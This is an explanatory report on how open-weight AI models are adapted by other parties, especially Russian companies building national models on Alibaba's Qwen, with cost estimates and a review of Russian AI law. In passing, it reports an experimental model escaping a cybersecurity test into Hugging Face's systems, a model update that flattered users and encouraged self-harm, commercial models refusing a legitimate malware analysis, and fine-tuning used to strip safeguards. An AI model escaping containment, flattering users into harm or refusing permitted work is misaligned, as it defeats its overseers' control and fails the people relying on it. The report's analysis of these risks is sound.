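# Open-weight AI models and authoritarian states: how released models are modified, which safeguards survive, and whether release should be restricted

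## What is an open-weight model, and why can its developer not control what others make of it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, train it further and pass the result on, and its developer can neither see nor stop this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. When a developer publishes the weights, university labs, small companies and speakers of neglected languages get the model for free, but so do governments that censor their citizens, along with those governments' armies and police forces.

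In 2024, people who worried about open-weight models were mostly concerned about American weights reaching China. By late 2026 the strongest open weights were Chinese, and American companies were building on them. The technical facts are the same whichever country releases the weights, but some of the older arguments about how to respond depend on which country it is.

### What the weights are and how training sets them

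A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the numbers the calculation multiplies by. Kimi K2, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion of them. The code that runs the calculation is short by comparison and often public, so a person with the weights has nearly everything needed to use the model.

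The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that this knowledge is difficult to remove through later training. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both patterns are common on the web.

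Developers turn the base model into a chatbot, called an instruction-tuned model, by training it on instructions paired with good replies and on requests it should decline. Some developers publish both kinds. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open models, lists a "Base" and an "Instruct" version of Kimi K2. Anyone who starts from a base model has no refusals to remove, because it hasn't been trained to refuse.

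Fine-tuning means further training on a small set of chosen examples. The developer's own instruction-tuning, which teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, is a form of fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights can use the same procedure to train the model to behave differently.

### A hosted model and a downloaded one

Most people use AI through a hosted model, sending requests to the provider's servers, where the weights stay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven degrees of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with all their data and code. The weights first leave the developer's control at the fifth degree. Some of the earlier degrees let customers send requests by program through an interface (an API) or pay the provider to fine-tune the model for them, but the developer still controls the weights.

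Casper and colleagues describe what changes at that point, and so do Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for matching access to capability. Put side by side, the provider's powers and their fate look like this:

| What the provider of a hosted model can do | What happens to that power after a download |
|---|---|
| See requests and look for patterns of abuse | The model runs on the user's machines, and no request reaches the developer |
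| Filter what goes in and what comes out | The filters are separate programs, and the user can leave them out |
| Limit or ban an account | There is no account |
| Patch the model or tighten its safeguards | Old copies stay as they are unless their holders choose to update |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can delete its own download page, and existing copies keep working |

OpenAI's experience illustrates the last two rows. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of a different model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found to have more than three million downloads a month. If that model had turned out badly, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies people had already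 downloaded.

Platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delete a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real barrier for casual users. Deletion is a much smaller barrier for anyone who has saved a copy or can find one elsewhere, and a government ministry can do either.

The developer of a hosted model doesn't fully control it either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that paying customers can use a hosted model's fine-tuning interface to override its guardrails. Their framework deserves attention because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, is a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models (the other, Concordia AI, works on AI safety). Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect this kind of attack and cut the customer off, which seems right as long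 as the provider is looking for such attacks.

A developer's control over its model can also block people with legitimate requests. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

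### Open weights are not open source

Journalists, companies and governments often call these models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that in AI the term mostly means open weights. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. The closest equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code, which developers rarely publish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard for software. None included the description of training data that the definition requires. Full openness is uncommon but possible, as a Swiss public consortium has published weights, data and training code together.

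An organisation with only the weights can keep training the model, but the missing parts limit what else it can do. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building fully open AI search systems, the organisation cannot readily rebuild the model on a different mixture of data, change the aim of pretraining, or try another architecture. If the original developer stops publishing, the organisation may reach a "dead end". A state that builds its national model on somebody else's weights accepts the same dependence.

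A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever its licence allows them to do afterwards. Meta's Llama models carried restrictions that kept them from counting as open source. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 asks for attribution from services with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. DeepSeek, another Chinese start-up, published its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. A licence doesn't change how a model runs, so it can't technically prevent people from breaking its terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) illustrates this with allegations that Chinese military users had adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

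### The problem of downstream modification

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) contrasted open release with access through a provider's interface, where the provider can enforce rules. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) listed five distinctive properties of open models, including that the developer cannot revoke access or monitor use. A developer who wants to keep a model from a particular government therefore cannot recall it after release or trace its copies, and whoever modifies a copy chooses its purpose.

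A company that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published, so every precaution that depends on the developer has to come before release. Z.AI took such precautions with its GLM-5.3 model. According to Tse and colleagues, it gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model to wider use through its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

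To trace a model after release, developers can try to add a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's output, or a fingerprint, which is a hidden trait that marks derivatives as descended from it. Tse and colleagues judge both harder to sustain in open models than in hosted ones, since anyone who holds the weights can remove them by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. Public download counts are also a poor guide to what states do. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese financial news report on Hugging Face's figures for early 2026, reports that among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters (another word for weights) made up 83 percent of all downloads, and those with over 100 billion made up 1 percent. An army can download a large model once and copy it internally as often as it likes, and only one download will be counted. Outsiders therefore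 learn about state use mainly from what the users publish, advertise or leak.

Toh and Jain point out that a developer's test of a model is no evidence that any of the derivatives others make from it would have passed. Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should assess the worst that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, as well as the model as it ships. They sort possible modifiers into four groups, from ordinary users with published tricks to organisations with money and computing power comparable to the developer's own. The largest open models need a lot of hardware and skill to run and retrain, which keeps hobbyists out to some degree but does little to keep out a determined state. One capable team can also do the hard work once and republish the result for everybody else.

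"Modification" covers three different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

One reason to modify an open-weight model is to add abilities. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the base for its flagship language model, and developers elsewhere tune open models for legal drafting or medical notes. Most developers who publish weights hope for this kind of use. But a security ministry could use the same methods to make a model fluent in a minority language so that it could read people's messages.

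Another change is removing safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable these safeguards. Most safety research on open weights concerns such changes. There is at least rough agreement on the extreme cases, such as help with biological weapons.

The third is changing political content. A model's replies about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, the invasion of Ukraine or the conduct of a ruling family depend on its training text and on its developer's decisions about what a good reply looks like. Those replies may reflect deliberate choices or neglect, and anyone who holds the weights can change them. There is no agreed standard for political content, and a measure that stopped a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent would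 not stop it from praising a president.

In practice the three overlap. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A ministry that only wanted to improve a model's Persian might therefore end up with one that also refuses fewer requests.

### States, competitors and companies

In an authoritarian state, leaders do not face elections they could lose, and courts and newspapers cannot effectively check them. China, Russia, Iran and the Gulf monarchies are examples. A strategic competitor is a state that another state, in this debate usually the United States, treats as a rival for military and technological power. China is both, but the United Arab Emirates is an authoritarian state and an American partner, so a rule written against competitors would not cover it.

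A private company in such a state is distinct from its government. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to a government symposium only after one of the company's models had drawn wide attention. Z.AI, by contrast, has state entities among its investors. A company that starts out independent may also not remain so. By one count, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had built localised DeepSeek models into their systems by March 2025, and some DeepSeek executives reportedly face travel restrictions.

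So a Chinese company's release of a model is weak evidence of what Beijing intends, even though Beijing encourages open release. Similarly, an army's use of a model does not show that the company helped, especially when the weights are open, since the army did not need to ask the company for access.

### From Llama to Qwen

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese labs built their first language models on Llama, then the leading open family. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model of the time, on a number of benchmarks. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) says Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. In September of that year, Alibaba's Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. Over six months of 2026, Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads, compared with 418 million for Google's open models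 and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). In November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world. By then Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, and the best open models trailed the best closed ones by two to five months, according to another Chinese news report on Hugging Face data, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American developers released between January and July 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones.

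## How is a released model turned into someone else's system, and what does that cost?

T-Tech, the technology arm of the Russian bank T-Bank, builds Russian-language models from Alibaba's Qwen and has published fairly full accounts of the process. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2025) describes how the company made its second large model, also called T-pro 2.0, from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B. The procedure is not specific to banks or to Russia, so a health service or a security ministry would follow much the same steps and could skip some of them.

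### Choosing a base

Qwen3 comes in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained all of them on text in 119 languages and dialects, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, says the family is popular because it performs well and has an Apache 2.0 licence with no extra usage limits.

Six of the eight models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing component picks a few blocks of weights to use for each token. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. It needs enough memory to hold all 235 billion, but does only as much calculation per token as a dense model with about 22 billion.

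Whoever adapts the model inherits its size, its internal layout and most of what it knows. The later steps work within those limits.

### Replacing the tokenizer

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 entries and, like most multilingual vocabularies, breaks Russian words into more fragments than English ones. On Wikipedia text in eight languages written in Cyrillic, it averages 3.63 tokens per word. T-Tech replaced 34,000 rarely used non-Cyrillic entries with Cyrillic ones, which lowered the average to 2.71. Because a model does a full round of calculation for every token, the same Cyrillic text now takes about a quarter less computation. About a third more of such text also fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

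The swap is harder than it sounds because this kind of tokenizer builds each entry by joining shorter pieces in a set order, and a new entry can't be reached unless all the joins leading to it exist too. T-Tech collected 35,700 candidate entries from four existing tokenizers and added the missing joins in four passes, after which about 95 percent of the candidates were reachable.

A new vocabulary makes a model worse at first, because each entry has its own row of weights and the new rows are of little use until the model has trained on text containing those entries. T-Tech compared both vocabularies on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, training each version further. The version with the new vocabulary scored 0.574 on MERA, a collection of Russian-language tests, and the version with the original scored 0.560. The difference is small, so the benefit is mostly speed, and it is largest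 for languages that the original vocabulary covered poorly, such as Kyrgyz.

### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the new owners train the model further to predict the next token, on text of their choosing. T-Tech trained its first large model, built on the older Qwen2.5, on 100 billion tokens of mostly Russian web pages, books, code and private data, then on 40 billion tokens that mixed ordinary text with instructions, according to its *T-pro-it-1.0* model card. It kept some English in the mixture. A model trained only on Russian can lose some of its English ability, because both languages share the same weights.

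For T-pro 2.0, T-Tech dropped raw text and used 40 billion tokens of instructions with replies, about half in Russian and a third in English. The much larger Qwen3-235B wrote all the replies. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation. T-Tech compared this recipe with one that kept some raw text, using a Russian version of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest with thirty problems. The instruction-only recipe scored 0.67 and the mixed one 0.60, a difference of about two problems.

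Fluency is easier to add this way than facts. Yandex, the Russian search company, adapted Qwen3-235B for its Alice assistant in 2025 and then trained a smaller model from scratch. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) describes both. In one experiment, Yandex's engineers continued training a model on encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to an internal test. The model scored 59.5 percent when they repeated the pages and 66.4 percent when they added questions and reworded versions of the same pages. When they later put this material into a much larger body of text, they did not get the gain they expected. They attribute this to dilution, because each useful fact now appeared less often in training.

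A government that wants its model to know the official account of an event would probably run into the same problem. One approved document among billions of training tokens would do very little. The government's engineers would have to produce many versions of the document and make sure they appear often in the training data. A second model could write them, but this would still take substantial extra work.

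### Supervised fine-tuning

The new owner then does its own instruction-tuning, on far less text than in the previous step. T-Tech started with about 14 million instructions from public collections and cut them to 468,000 by removing duplicates and poor items and by balancing subjects and difficulty. For each instruction, one of two Chinese models, Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3, wrote eight replies, and a separate scoring model helped choose among them. T-Tech also added about 30,000 reasoning problems translated from English.

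Sber, Russia's largest bank, built its GigaChat models from scratch and used a more expensive method for this step. Professional annotators assessed the dialogues for accuracy, safety and adherence to instructions, according to *GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025). Sber trained one of its open models on about 250,000 items. T-Tech needed less human labour because Alibaba and DeepSeek had already published models good enough to write the replies.

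Supervised fine-tuning sets the language, length and tone of a model's replies, teaches it formats such as a legal memo or a police report, and determines which requests it refuses. It is a poor way to teach facts. Yandex's engineers cite research in which models learned unfamiliar facts slowly at this stage and invented things more often after heavy training on them.

A developer can give the model a new name without further training. The sample code on the T-pro 1.0 model card starts the conversation with a line telling the model it is T-pro, a virtual assistant at T-Technologies.

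### Preference training

A model that has learned to imitate good replies will still produce bad ones. In preference training it sees two replies to the same request, one better than the other, and training pushes it towards the better one. T-Tech used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)] )

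Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the likelihoods of the good and bad replies. A known weakness is that the loss can fall even when both replies become less likely, as long as the bad one drops faster. Sber's team found that DPO widened the gap between good and bad replies without making the good ones more accurate, and that their model became unstable and produced made-up information. They changed the formula to give more weight to the good reply.

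T-Tech ran DPO on 100,000 instructions. For each one, T-pro generated sixteen replies, the scoring model ranked them, and T-Tech used the best and worst as the pair. The best reply was therefore always something T-pro could already write. Some developers then use online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new replies that are scored during training. Sber added this stage to its newest large model and credits it with the gains in following instructions, according to the *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* model card. T-Tech left it out and acknowledges that its model may be less robust on unfamiliar tasks as a result.

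T-Tech tested the finished model alongside the Qwen3-32B it had started from, so the effect of the whole procedure is visible:

| Test (all in Russian) | Qwen3-32B | T-pro 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard requests from real users (WildChat Hard Ru) | 59.6 | 72.6 |
| Hard general requests (Arena Hard Ru) | 84.0 | 91.1 |
| School olympiad mathematics (T-Math) | 0.529 | 0.541 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 0.706 | 0.704 |
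| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.606 | 0.591 |

T-pro 2.0 is clearly better than Qwen at answering Russian speakers and about equally good at mathematics and science. The improvement in conversation may be slightly overstated, because a DeepSeek model judged the first two tests and may have favoured a familiar style, since an earlier DeepSeek model had helped write the training replies. On tasks that require using software tools, T-Tech expects T-pro 2.0 to do about as well as the original Qwen model or slightly worse.

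### Training a small correction instead of the whole model

Every training step so far can change all of a model's weights, but it doesn't have to. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

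where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W is 5,120 by 5,120, a typical size in a model with 32 billion parameters. The builder chooses a rank, which is the width of B and the height of A, and 16 is a common choice. B then has 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers and A has the same, so training adjusts about 164,000 numbers instead of 26.2 million, or 0.6 percent.

This method mainly saves memory. Full training stores several additional numbers for every weight it adjusts, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight with common settings. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs around 512 gigabytes, which requires several of the largest AI chips working together. Frozen weights need only 2 bytes each, or 64 gigabytes in total, and the additional numbers are stored only for the small matrices. Computation falls by only about a third, because every example still has to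 pass through the entire model.

After training, the builder can add BA into W to get an ordinary model that runs as fast as the original. Or they can keep the correction in a small separate file and swap it for others, so that one copy of a large model can handle different tasks for several departments.

A correction of rank 16 can shift a matrix's output in only sixteen independent directions. That is usually enough for a new tone or document format but restrictive for a new language and the facts that go with it, so developers who want those tend to train all the weights or choose a much higher rank.

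### Connecting the model to private documents

A ministry can get answers from its own files without training a model on them by using retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits the documents into passages, stores a numerical summary of each, and finds the passages closest to a user's question. It then pastes those passages into the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. The model's weights stay the same. Staff can add a file and ask about it a minute later, or delete it just as easily.

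The software for this is also free. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, the first AI assistant for government employees on Russia's official software register ran on Ollama, an American program for running models locally, and ChromaDB, an American database for stored passages. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*, by the journalists' network OCCRP, reports that Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, planned a chatbot for searching material it had collected. The chatbot could return a person's birth date, phone number and licence plate, and would have started with 30 users.

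Retrieval can make up for a fair amount of missing knowledge. In Yandex's tests, a small model with a search engine easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. Retrieval works less well when the search returns the wrong passages. When Yandex's engineers added documents that were related to a question but didn't contain the answer, the model's scores fell by 30 to 40 percent compared with having no documents. After they trained it on examples with irrelevant text, its scores fell by 10 percent. Retrieval also doesn't improve the model's reasoning, so a small model may still fail on a question that requires combining a dozen files, even when it is given all of them.

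### Running it offline

The last step is to put the model on computers that the owner controls, with no connection to the outside if secrecy requires it. The T-pro 1.0 card gives the code for this, and it runs to about a dozen lines. For its public demonstration of T-pro 2.0, T-Tech used a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and served around 20 people at once. It also made the model about 1.85 times faster with speculative decoding, in which a very small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. Sber's 432-billion-parameter model needs more, and its published launch command spreads the work over eight chips. (A later section deals with what such hardware costs a state.)

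Once the model runs offline, its developer can no longer control it or maintain it for the owner. The model's knowledge stops at its last training run, and someone local has to find and fix any faults. T-Tech's model card for T-pro 1.0 makes those who deploy the model wholly responsible for how they use it.

### The arithmetic

A common rule estimates the computation needed to train a language model:

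operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how every weight should change takes about four more operations, which makes six. (LoRA skips about two of these.)

Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion, or about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. T-Tech trained it on 40 billion more tokens, which took 6 × 32 billion × 40 billion, or about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, 900 times fewer.

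An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40 percent of its theoretical peak. At that rate, Alibaba's pretraining run would take 4.8 million chip-hours and T-Tech's further training about 5,300, which 64 chips could finish in three and a half days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the pretraining would cost almost $10 million and the further training about $11,000.

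T-Tech's actual computation was higher. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so if Qwen3-235B wrote all 40 billion tokens of training text, it would have increased the computation by as much as a quarter. T-Tech also had models write nearly four million candidate replies for fine-tuning and 1.6 million for preference training, trained a scoring model, and tested recipes it didn't use. Even if this extra work made the total five times larger, adaptation would still take less than one percent of the computation used to train the original model.

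The factor of 900 is specific to T-Tech because it depends on how much further training a builder wants. The parameter count is the same before and after, so it cancels out and the factor depends only on the number of training tokens. The Korean derivative of Llama in the table comes from *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which used it for comparison.

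| Adapted model | Starting model | Tokens in original training | Further tokens | Original ÷ further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 40 billion | 900 |
| T-pro 1.0 | Qwen2.5 | up to 18 trillion | 142 billion | up to 127 |
| Korean derivative | Llama-3.1-8B | about 15 trillion | 500 billion | 30 |
| Yandex's Alice AI LLM | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 36 trillion | several trillion | about 10 |

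*Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) quotes Yandex as writing that starting from Qwen's weights takes "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from random ones. That looks like a small saving next to T-Tech's, and the likely reason is in the last row. Yandex continued pretraining on several trillion tokens, and 3.6 trillion would be a tenth of what Alibaba used. It wanted a model with deep knowledge of Russian law, literature and history, which takes far more text than teaching an already capable model to converse well in Russian.

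T-Bank also says that building on existing models cuts costs by up to 90 percent, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. This is compatible with 900 times less computation, because spending on salaries and data preparation doesn't shrink in proportion to chip time, and a bank training its own model from scratch would probably not have attempted one as costly as Qwen3-32B.

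### What adaptation does not supply

The same Russia Program analysis concludes that Russian companies can fine-tune models on small clusters but cannot train them from scratch. Yandex has now trained one from scratch. The new model has 80 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them per token, and was trained on roughly 18 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that took about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, while adapting Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with 3.6 trillion tokens would have taken about 4.8 × 10²³. So Yandex probably used less computation to train the new model than to adapt Alibaba's, and the new model is better than the adapted one at mathematics, programming and Russian facts. Starting from someone else's weights saves a great deal of computation if the builder wants that particular model with modest changes, but the saving can vanish if the builder wants extensive changes to a large model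 and would be content with a smaller one.

Chips are still a constraint. A country that downloads a model's weights needs fewer chips for training, but it also needs chips to run the finished model, and that number grows with the number of users. Russia has been under an embargo on Nvidia's advanced AI chips since 2022. Its grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta reporting cited by bne IntelliNews.

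Developers also have to find training data. Yandex had its own web crawler, its search index and the questions that people put to Alice, but its data still had large gaps. When its engineers looked up pages that would have helped the model answer test questions, more than 60 percent were missing from the final training text. Some had never been collected, and filters had removed others. Using their best filter on everything would have taken more than 200,000 chip-hours, nearly forty times the estimate above for T-Tech's further training, so they built a series of filters that needed less computing and kept about 95 percent of the useful pages. A ministry without a search engine would start with much less data than Yandex had.

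Adapting a model takes few people. The T-pro 2.0 paper credits fifteen, two of whom handled the training pipelines, and a country that has lost many engineers can still staff a team of that size. RFE/RL (2025), the American-funded broadcaster, lists the exodus of technical talent among the things holding Russian AI back. The shortage probably hurts more in building models from scratch, where experience counts for more and mistakes are expensive. Sber's team used about 1.8 trillion tokens to teach one GigaChat model to handle longer texts, 45 times as many as T-Tech used in its further training, and found afterwards that a small fraction of the training steps would have been enough. Experienced people can also find work elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad, among them Nebius, a computing company that Yandex's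 founder set up in the Netherlands.

A builder who only adapts released models also has to wait for the next release. When Alibaba replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, T-Tech could reuse its data and know-how, but it had to train again because its changes to the old weights could not be used in the new ones.

Adapting a released model can teach a company some of what it needs to stop depending on others. Yandex first developed its methods for choosing and rewriting text while adapting Qwen. Many of those methods had to change before they worked in a full training run, which also caused new problems, such as a sudden jump in errors that hadn't appeared in smaller models. Yandex already knew some of this from training earlier models from scratch, but the new model still took about six months. It also used published Chinese research, including an attention design from Moonshot's Kimi models and DeepSeek's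 method of routing tokens to experts. Yandex is now using the new model to test designs for its next reasoning model, according to *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026), from the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы.

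## Which authoritarian states have built national models on open weights?

Russia is the best-documented case because its companies publish papers, model cards and engineering blogs about their work. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have national models with known foreign bases, while Iran has announced one without naming its base. The reliability of these accounts depends on their source. An engineer who writes that training began from Qwen's weights has first-hand knowledge, while testers who study a chatbot's answers can only infer its base, and a minister announcing a model has reasons to exaggerate.

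### The Russian companies

Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and the phone operator MTS lead Russian model development. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that none of the four is a start-up and that all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. The state controls Sber. Yandex was the country's largest private technology company until its owners sold it to investors the government had approved. Their models are therefore national in a loose sense, since companies built them but could hardly have done so against the Kremlin's wishes.

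Yandex has used Qwen's weights at least twice. It built YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen2.5-32B and Alice AI LLM, introduced in October 2025, from the much larger Qwen3-235B. Its engineers have publicly described both adaptations. (bne IntelliNews merges their two statements into one quotation, which makes it look as if a single model had two bases.) T-Bank has also openly described adapting Qwen2.5 and then Qwen3-32B for its T-pro models.

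The evidence on MTS's model, Cotype, is a little weaker. bne IntelliNews reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested Cotype and concluded that MTS had built it on Qwen2.5-32B. Kuteynikov and Popovets say that MTS has used successive generations of Qwen, and they link to the company's engineering blog. It is therefore fairly certain that Cotype is based on Qwen, but the evidence for the exact version comes from the newspaper's tests. Those tests also suggested that BerryLM, a model from the online retailer Wildberries, is based on Qwen.

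Tests of this kind can mislead, because a model trained on another model's replies, as T-pro 2.0 was, can write like that model without sharing any of its weights. A chatbot that sounds like Qwen may be a modified Qwen or a different model trained on Qwen's replies.

Sber says it trained GigaChat itself. Its release notes, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, describe the 702-billion-parameter Ultra model as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on Sber's own text collection, without anyone else's weights. Sber took three design ideas from DeepSeek: mixture-of-experts layers, a way of compressing what the model stores about earlier text, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek had published all three, and a team can implement them without using DeepSeek's weights.

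The Russia Program nevertheless writes that models from Yandex and Sber are reportedly retrained Chinese ones. That was true of Yandex's flagship, but the better evidence suggests that Sber's GigaChat is not a retrained Chinese model. Novaya Gazeta Europe's testers made an exception for it. Sber also published the base model of its newest release, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, along with copies of the weights saved during training, so outsiders can look for signs of DeepSeek's weights. Publishing these would be risky for a company hiding a borrowed model.

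About 5.5 trillion tokens of GigaChat 3's training text were synthetic, and the release notes don't name the models that wrote them. If Chinese models wrote a large share, some of GigaChat's ability would come from those models, even though it has none of their weights.

Sber's independence lowered the quality of its models, at least at first. In June 2025, Clark (2025) noted in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 417* that GigaChat's open-weight models scored well below Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. *T-pro 2.0* reports that on hard general requests in Russian, T-pro 2.0 scored 91.1, Sber's GigaChat 2 Max 61.4 and YandexGPT 5 Pro 19.1, though T-Tech had an interest in that result. YandexGPT 5 Pro also started from Qwen, so starting from Qwen evidently didn't guarantee a good result.

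Sber has since narrowed the gap. By its own figures, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averages 60.1 across fifteen tests and DeepSeek V3.2 averages 61.0, though DeepSeek has released V4. Sber's model does better on MERA and much worse at operating a computer through a command line (13.5 against 29.2). Novaya Gazeta Europe's testers, however, found that GigaChat failed some basic tasks.

Yandex moved closer to Sber's position by training an 80-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2026. The model scored 67.9 percent on a set of difficult Russian factual questions, compared with 65.9 for the Qwen-based model Yandex had adapted earlier and 65.4 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. On Russian-language questions about law, it led DeepSeek's model by nine points. On English trivia, it scored 79.0, below the adapted model's 84.0. Yandex wrote the Russian tests itself, but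 it has published the factual set so that others can repeat the comparison.

### "Sovereign" and "national" models in Russian law

On 26 July 2026 Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first law on large AI models. It covers general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters, a low threshold that even the smallest relatives of T-pro would meet. The law creates two official statuses.

A sovereign model must be Russian-made throughout. Its developer must control it from beginning to end and be able to reproduce it in full, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad*. The reproduction requirement rules out anything built on Qwen, because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so nobody in Russia could repeat the training. A national model may contain foreign components if they are openly licensed and the Russian developer keeps control of them.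 Qwen3's Apache licence should qualify, so T-pro 2.0, which is built on Qwen3, looks like the kind of model this status was meant to cover.

The other conditions are the same for both. According to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), the developer must be a company that is at least half Russian-owned, and it must answer users' requests and store their data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

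The government's first draft, from March 2026, was much stricter. It would have required developers to train sovereign and national models in Russia, on Russian data, under the direction of Russian citizens. Companies replied that no Russian model met the sovereign standard, since all used foreign components and open datasets, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). In June the government dropped the rules on data and citizenship and cut the bill from 21 articles to 13. A source told the business outlet RBC that under the changed definitions, Sber's model would count as sovereign and Yandex's as national. Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch, complained that the law would cement a monopoly of Sber and Yandex.

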